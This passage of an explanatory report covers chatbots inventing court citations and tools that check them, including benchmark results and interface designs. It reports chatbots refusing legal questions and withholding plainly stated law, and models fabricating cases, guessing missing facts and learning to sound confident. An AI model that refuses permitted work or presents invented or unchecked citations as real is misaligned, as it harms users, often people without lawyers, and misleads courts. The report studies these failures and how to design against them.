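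With search, GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case and every citation whose case name did not match its volume and page. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers made up the nonexistent cases by using series of law reports that do not exist, while ChatGPT's inventions usually name a real series. The second result is more encouraging, because the mismatched names are more like the fakes in *Mata*.

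False alarms were a bigger problem. Only about 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error. For Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model running in the company's programming agent, the figure was 76%, but the model found only 63% of the errors.

Gaps in CourtListener's database caused some false alarms. The excerpts included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, flagged 66% of them as fake, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.8. The stronger models were more likely to look elsewhere. For instance, after CourtListener failed to find *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, GPT-5 searched the web and found another court document that cited it.

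Schwartz made the opposite mistake when he took repeated failed searches as a sign that ChatGPT had better sources. A reply can help the user avoid both errors by naming the database and describing exactly what the search found. Finding a different case at the cited volume and page shows that the citation is wrong, while an empty result means the user needs to look elsewhere.

### The cost of refusing

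A chatbot that refused every legal question would avoid inventing cases, but it would also withhold a lot of real law. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks if they have 30 days to appeal. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. A chatbot that answers yes can cite a real rule and still be wrong. A refusal avoids that mistake but doesn't tell the person the deadline, which the rules state plainly.

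The best reply gives the 60-day limit and explains that it applies because a federal agency is involved. Taranukhin and Shwartz write that, besides answering in full or abstaining, a model can limit its answer to what the source supports, ask for a missing fact, warn about an uncertainty or correct a mistaken assumption. They wrote the 18 sample answers in their pilot themselves, so the pilot shows how to grade such replies but not how often chatbots give them.

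When a lawyer asks for cases holding X, the most useful reply may be to correct the assumption that such cases exist. If a search finds only decisions that reject X, the lawyer needs to know that before writing the brief. A bare "I don't know" would leave out the search's most important finding.

Refusals probably hurt people without lawyers most. About three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to figures that Lou and Shin cite. Many of these people can't open a legal database after a refusal, as a lawyer can, but a chatbot that guesses is dangerous for them too.

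Users often leave out facts that matter because they do not know which ones do. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models filled in missing information with assumptions 41% of the time. A model would often do better to ask a question than to guess or refuse. In the appeal example, a chatbot only has to ask who the other party was.

Users may also prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. Someone who gets "I don't know" can rephrase the question until the model gives an answer, or switch to a competitor. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence, so a page of confident text may well seem more helpful than a sentence admitting that the model doesn't know. If people rate answers that way and developers train on the ratings, models will learn to sound sure.

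Abstention can also make people trust a model's remaining answers too much. A model can decline some requests and guess at others without looking anything up, but a lawyer who has seen it decline several might assume that it has checked the cases it does provide.

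## What the screen should show: warnings, links and citation checks

The company behind a chatbot decides whether to show lawyers warnings, links, highlighting or automatic checks alongside its answers. Any of these might correct a mistaken belief about the software, or might get people to check their citations without changing what they believe. Most experiments have measured behaviour, so the evidence is much better on whether these features make people check than on whether they correct people's beliefs.

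### Standing warnings

When Schwartz wrote his brief in early 2023, ChatGPT's opening screen said that the chatbot might occasionally generate incorrect information. Bard, which Cohen used, had a similar notice under its text box. Neither notice would have done much to correct the belief that a chatbot is a search engine, because search engines also return incorrect information.

A better warning would describe the error and how to check for it, such as "This program can invent court decisions. Look up every case by its volume and page." The software could show the warning only when an answer contains a citation, so that people are less likely to stop noticing it.

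Experiments that test whether people heed a permanent notice are hard to find, and the court cases are not encouraging. The Washington lawyer who used Lexis's AI admitted ignoring its warning. Training can fail too. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, in which a junior lawyer drafted at least ten filings with hallucinations, although she and her two supervisors had attended a course on the ethics of using AI. She told the judge, "I made a big mistake. I was lazy." However, lawyers who heed a warning do not end up at sanction hearings, so we can't tell from these cases how often warnings work.

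### Answers that express doubt

A permanent warning is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A chatbot can instead express doubt about a particular answer, and the wording affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists reliance rates of 4% for answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's".

Chatbot answers that express doubt may also prompt people to check sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had six people answer quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot's answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time otherwise, but six people are far too few to settle the matter.

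A much larger experiment had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without the expressions of doubt. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but", had a smaller effect that could have been chance. People without the AI got 74% right, at least as good as any other group, but an AI that is wrong half the time is unusually unreliable.

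The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so these gave no clue to which answers were wrong. When the AI was wrong and expressed doubt in the first person, 52% of people got the question right, compared with 44% when it expressed none. Doubts that matched the AI's actual errors would probably help more.

The researchers also asked people why they thought the system expressed doubt. Of the 186 who had seen it do so, 102 gave reasons such as the system finding no answer or finding conflicting ones. That was reasonable, since the answers came with links. But a lawyer who made the same guess about a chatbot that answers from its training alone would become more careful while still thinking of it as a search engine.

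People who saw the first-person doubts were less willing to use the system again, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid the more effective wording.

### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose one car from each of several pairs by comparing cargo space with length. In their first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool running on a language model. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the model usually got wrong. For that pair, 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine, yet the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

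In the second experiment, all 120 participants used a language model. For some, the software highlighted a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the software also marked the more probable numbers in green. The improvement came mostly from people who saw a number in red and asked the model again.

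Asking again worked in the study because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query about that pair after the first. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT about his cases again, it only made up more. A red highlight on a citation would have to send the lawyer to a record of real decisions, not back to the chatbot. The researchers had also chosen an error that the model made with low confidence. The software will not highlight a wrong page number if the model is confident about it.

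Even so, a lawyer might learn more from a page number marked in red as uncertain than from a general warning. A database records the page each case starts on, so a program that assigns low confidence to the number is very unlikely to be copying it from a database.

### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with a fictional chatbot's answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither.

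| What came with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links and explanation | 80% | 77% |

*The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why people with no other help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.*

Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, whereas explanations made them more likely to accept answers whether right or wrong. When a chatbot writes three fluent paragraphs about a case, it is giving an explanation.

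People clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of the answers that had links. Some of the benefit came from those clicks, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. But 29 wrote that they had rejected answers that had no links, so a missing link can also act as a warning. A chatbot could strengthen this warning by marking each case it had not looked up.

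The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened one beside a wrong answer had a good chance of seeing the contradiction. A misgrounded legal citation is harder to catch by opening the link.

People also overestimate, or at least overstate, how much they check. In the experiment with medical questions, people said they had used their own reading of the linked pages for about two thirds of the answers, but they had clicked a link for only about one third. Some may have read only the titles. A lawyer who swears that he "checked the source" may likewise be sincere but have done little checking.

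### Making people stop first

Designers can also add a step before people accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the others, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

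When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time in the versions that slowed them down. This is a fairly small effect (0.36 standard deviations), and people without AI still did much better on those questions. One ordinary version also showed a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

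The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. Lawyers may enjoy it more than most people, but perhaps not in the middle of the night. Reeves sent back his second motion at 2:45 on a Sunday morning.

A more basic problem with applying this result to citations is that nobody can work out whether a case exists just by thinking, whereas a person who stops to think about a picture of a meal can look at it again and notice the rice. Clicking to accept a notice, as Morgan & Morgan's staff now must, takes even less thought. A legal version would have to require the lookup itself. A program could block the export of a brief until the user had opened each decision and selected the passage that supports the point. The Florida court ordered Keefe to mark those passages after he had filed. Marking them before filing would be tedious, but it is close to what lawyers are supposed to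 do anyway.

### How an automatic existence check works

Software can check whether a case exists without a language model, using a public record such as CourtListener's:

1. **Find the citations.** The program searches the brief for a number, the abbreviation of a series and another number, such as "925 F.3d 1339".
2. **Look up each one.** The record returns the decision that starts on that page, or no match.
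3. **If nothing starts there, find out what is printed on the page.** A list of the first pages in each volume is enough to work this out.
4. **Compare the details.** The program compares the parties, court and year in the brief with those in the record, allowing for abbreviations and small typing errors.
5. **Show the result.** The user sees the decision with a link, a mismatch, or a note that this database has no match.

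The third step matters for "Varghese" because page 1339 is inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts on page 1291. *Who Checks the Citations?* prints a sample run in which CourtListener found a Supreme Court decision by its first page but returned "not found" for a page nine further on. A simple lookup of "Varghese" would therefore probably return "not found", which Schwartz could have explained away as a gap in the database. A message that another case occupies the page would be much harder to explain away.

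The check also has to compare both the name and the number, as three of the fakes that Castel examined show:

| Fake citation in *Mata* | Looking up only the number | Looking up only the name |
|---|---|---|
| "Varghese", 925 F.3d 1339 | A page inside *J.D. v. Azar* | No such case |
| "Petersen v. Iran Air", 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | The first page of *United States v. ISS Marine Services* | No such case |
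| "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", 516 F.3d 1237 | A page inside *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* | A real Supreme Court case, printed elsewhere |

A program that only checked whether a decision starts at the cited page would pass "Petersen", and one that only searched for the name would pass "Zicherman". The program would have to check that the name matches a decision at the cited page, and there may be more than one. "Varghese" cites a case at 92 F.3d 1074, where Castel found two brief orders from other cases, so the program would have to compare the name with both.

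The main weakness of a CourtListener check is missing records. *Who Checks the Citations?* examined federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of their 27,949 citations, or about 10%. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Four of the five fakes in *Johnson v. Dunn* had Westlaw numbers, so CourtListener might have returned nothing for them, just as it does for many real cases.

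### How well AI checkers do

An AI checker can also search elsewhere when a lookup fails, and it can read the decision. In their June 2026 benchmark, the same researchers tested models with search tools on 390 short texts and reported the results by type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
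| Wrong page within the right case | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Case misdescribed | 83% | 66% | 60% |

*Share of each kind of error that the model found, rounded.*

Gemini's perfect scores on the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because a checker could catch every fake by flagging every citation. Only 17% of what Gemini flagged was wrong.

All three did worst on page numbers within a case, partly because about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in commercial databases. But GPT-5's results on quotations are encouraging, since the researchers changed only a word or two in each quotation. Invented quotations like those in *Noland* should be easier to catch.

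The checking is slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It reached its limit of 30 steps on about 30% of all excerpts, and it often repeated searches that had already failed. The checkers found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made years before ChatGPT, including a citation to volume 216 instead of 276.

### A brief with sixty citations

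Suppose a lawyer runs a checker on a brief with 60 citations, 14 of them fake, as in *Flycatcher*. The checker catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real cases. On average it will find 12.6 fakes, miss 1.4, and raise 2.3 false alarms among the 46 real citations. The lawyer has to look into about 15 flagged citations instead of all 60, and most of those flagged will be fake. But if the misses are independent, there is still a 77% chance that at least one fake gets through.

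We can roughly substitute rates measured in the benchmark. For the fakes, we can use each model's success rate on mismatched names and numbers, the error most like ChatGPT's inventions. For false alarms, we can assume that CourtListener lacks 10% of the real cases and apply each model's measured rate of wrongly flagging such cases, which is 25% for GPT-5, 11% for Opus 4.8 and 66% for Gemini.

| Checker | Fakes found | Fakes missed | False alarms |
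|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 12.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 0 | 1.2 or more |
| Opus 4.8 | 11.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 0 | 3.0 or more |

*Average numbers for a brief with 14 fake and 46 real citations. For the three models, the false alarms are only those due to gaps in CourtListener.*

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the models worked on short excerpts and would have more chances to make mistakes in a full brief. They also leave out false alarms about quotations and page numbers. GPT-5 looks like the better checker for a lawyer, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check and missing a fake citation can cost thousands of dollars.

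The same checker becomes more annoying as briefs get better, because a larger share of its flags are wrong. At the assumed rates, a brief with one fake among 60 citations would produce on average about three false alarms and 0.9 correct flags, so fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. A lawyer who sees this every week may start to dismiss the flags. The program can reduce the problem by showing what it found. "A different case starts on this page" deserves more attention than "not in this database", and a single red mark for both would hide the difference.

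### Labels and marked changes

A citation check does little for people who do not realise that they are using AI, or who think it is only editing. Google already labels its AI Overviews, but the label doesn't show readers what to check, and it is lost when somebody copies a sentence into a brief. A label beside each cited source, stating whether the software had opened it, would be more useful to a solicitor looking for a footnote. Word processors could also record which passages came from an AI feature, so that a supervisor would know which ones to check. That would have helped Cranford, who did not know that Reeves's additions came from ChatGPT.

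An editing tool should list separately any quotation, citation, name or number that was not in the original, rather than rely on marking every insertion and deletion. Ordinary software can compare two versions exactly, so the marks would not depend on the model's account of what it had changed. But after a thorough rewrite nearly everything is marked, and an invented quotation is easy to miss among hundreds of harmless changes.

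The same comparison would work on summaries. A program that searched the trial transcript for each witness named in Aarons's brief should have found no trace of the four invented ones. It would not have caught false testimony attributed to a real witness, because that witness's name is in the transcript. Catching that would require a link from each statement in the summary to the transcript page that supports it, and somebody would have to read the page.

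These designs follow from how the errors happened, but there seems to be no experiment that tests them on lawyers.

### Whether a green tick makes lawyers careless

If the screen shows checks, such as a green tick beside each real case, lawyers may trust them too much and stop reading the cases. Source links already have a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues added source links to wrong answers that came without explanations, people's confidence in their final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. They also became less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sohn and colleagues cite research in which even irrelevant citations raised people's trust.

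The best reply is that people in the same experiment by Kim and colleagues were more confident with links but accepted fewer wrong answers. A check can make people somewhat complacent and still leave them better off if fewer errors get through.

Whether an existence check reduces the number of missed errors depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a brief like Feldman's cites 14 fake cases and eight real ones with false quotations, and a lawyer would normally read half of the cited cases and catch every error in them. Eleven of the 22 errors would remain. If a perfect existence check removed all 14 fakes, but its ticks reassured the lawyer so much that they read nothing, eight errors would remain. The check would help even in this extreme case.

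The result reverses with two fakes and eight false quotations, because reading half of the cases would leave five errors and trusting the ticks would leave eight. The objection therefore gets stronger as chatbots search more and invent fewer cases. An existence check that was clearly worth having in 2023 could do harm later if it replaced reading the cases.

Designers can limit this by replacing the tick with a much narrower statement, such as "This case exists. Nobody has checked that it supports your point." A link to the passage most likely to be relevant would make the case easier to read. We don't know whether busy lawyers would respond to the narrower wording.

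### Who should carry the burden

Courts have put almost all the responsibility on the person who signs the filing. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but that the rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". A New York court rule that took effect in June 2026 lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it. It includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt, requiring lawyers to "independently ensure" that their filings contain no fabricated material. By contrast, the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*.

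This approach makes sense because only the lawyer knows what the brief is for, has promised the court to make a reasonable inquiry, and can refuse to sign. If lawyers could blame the software, they would also have less reason to check it. But judges do not fully agree on how much warning lawyers are owed. In *McCarthy v. DEA*, a 2026 federal appeals case, the majority limited a lawyer's sanction to a reprimand because the court had not previously cautioned the profession about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary, the New York State Bar Association reports.

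One argument for putting more of the burden on designers is that the mistake is predictable. Judges now tell lawyers that everybody knows chatbots invent cases. If that is true, the companies know it too, and they can add a check that cited cases exist once for all their users, while each lawyer has to remember to check every brief. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* suggests that claims against AI companies for defective design or failure to warn may become viable. It cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court refused to dismiss claims about the design of an algorithm. However, that case was not about legal research, and no settled doctrine makes a company liable for a chatbot's fake citations.

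Warning users about errors is a good defense for a company only if users can act on the warning, and "may generate incorrect information" gives a lawyer very little to act on. A company could also argue that a general chatbot is not a legal product, but this argument is weak when the chatbot readily produces citations in perfect legal form.

Software can compare a case's name and number with a public record in moments, so a company that lets its chatbot write legal citations should be expected to run that check or mark the citations as unchecked. The lawyer should still decide whether a case supports an argument, because that takes legal judgment and knowledge of the client's facts. This division need not reduce the lawyer's duty to the court, since a lawyer who signs a filing after relying on a faulty check can still be answerable for it.

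Companies can only check citations against records they can get, so courts and legal publishers share some of the responsibility. The US federal courts' system charges by the page, and free databases often lack the official page numbers. CanLII offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, and *Who Checks the Citations?* cites a ruling that describes verifying a case as "a simple search on CanLII". American courts cannot assume that checking a case is this easy, especially for people representing themselves, who have no professional training and often no other way to find out whether a chatbot's case is real.
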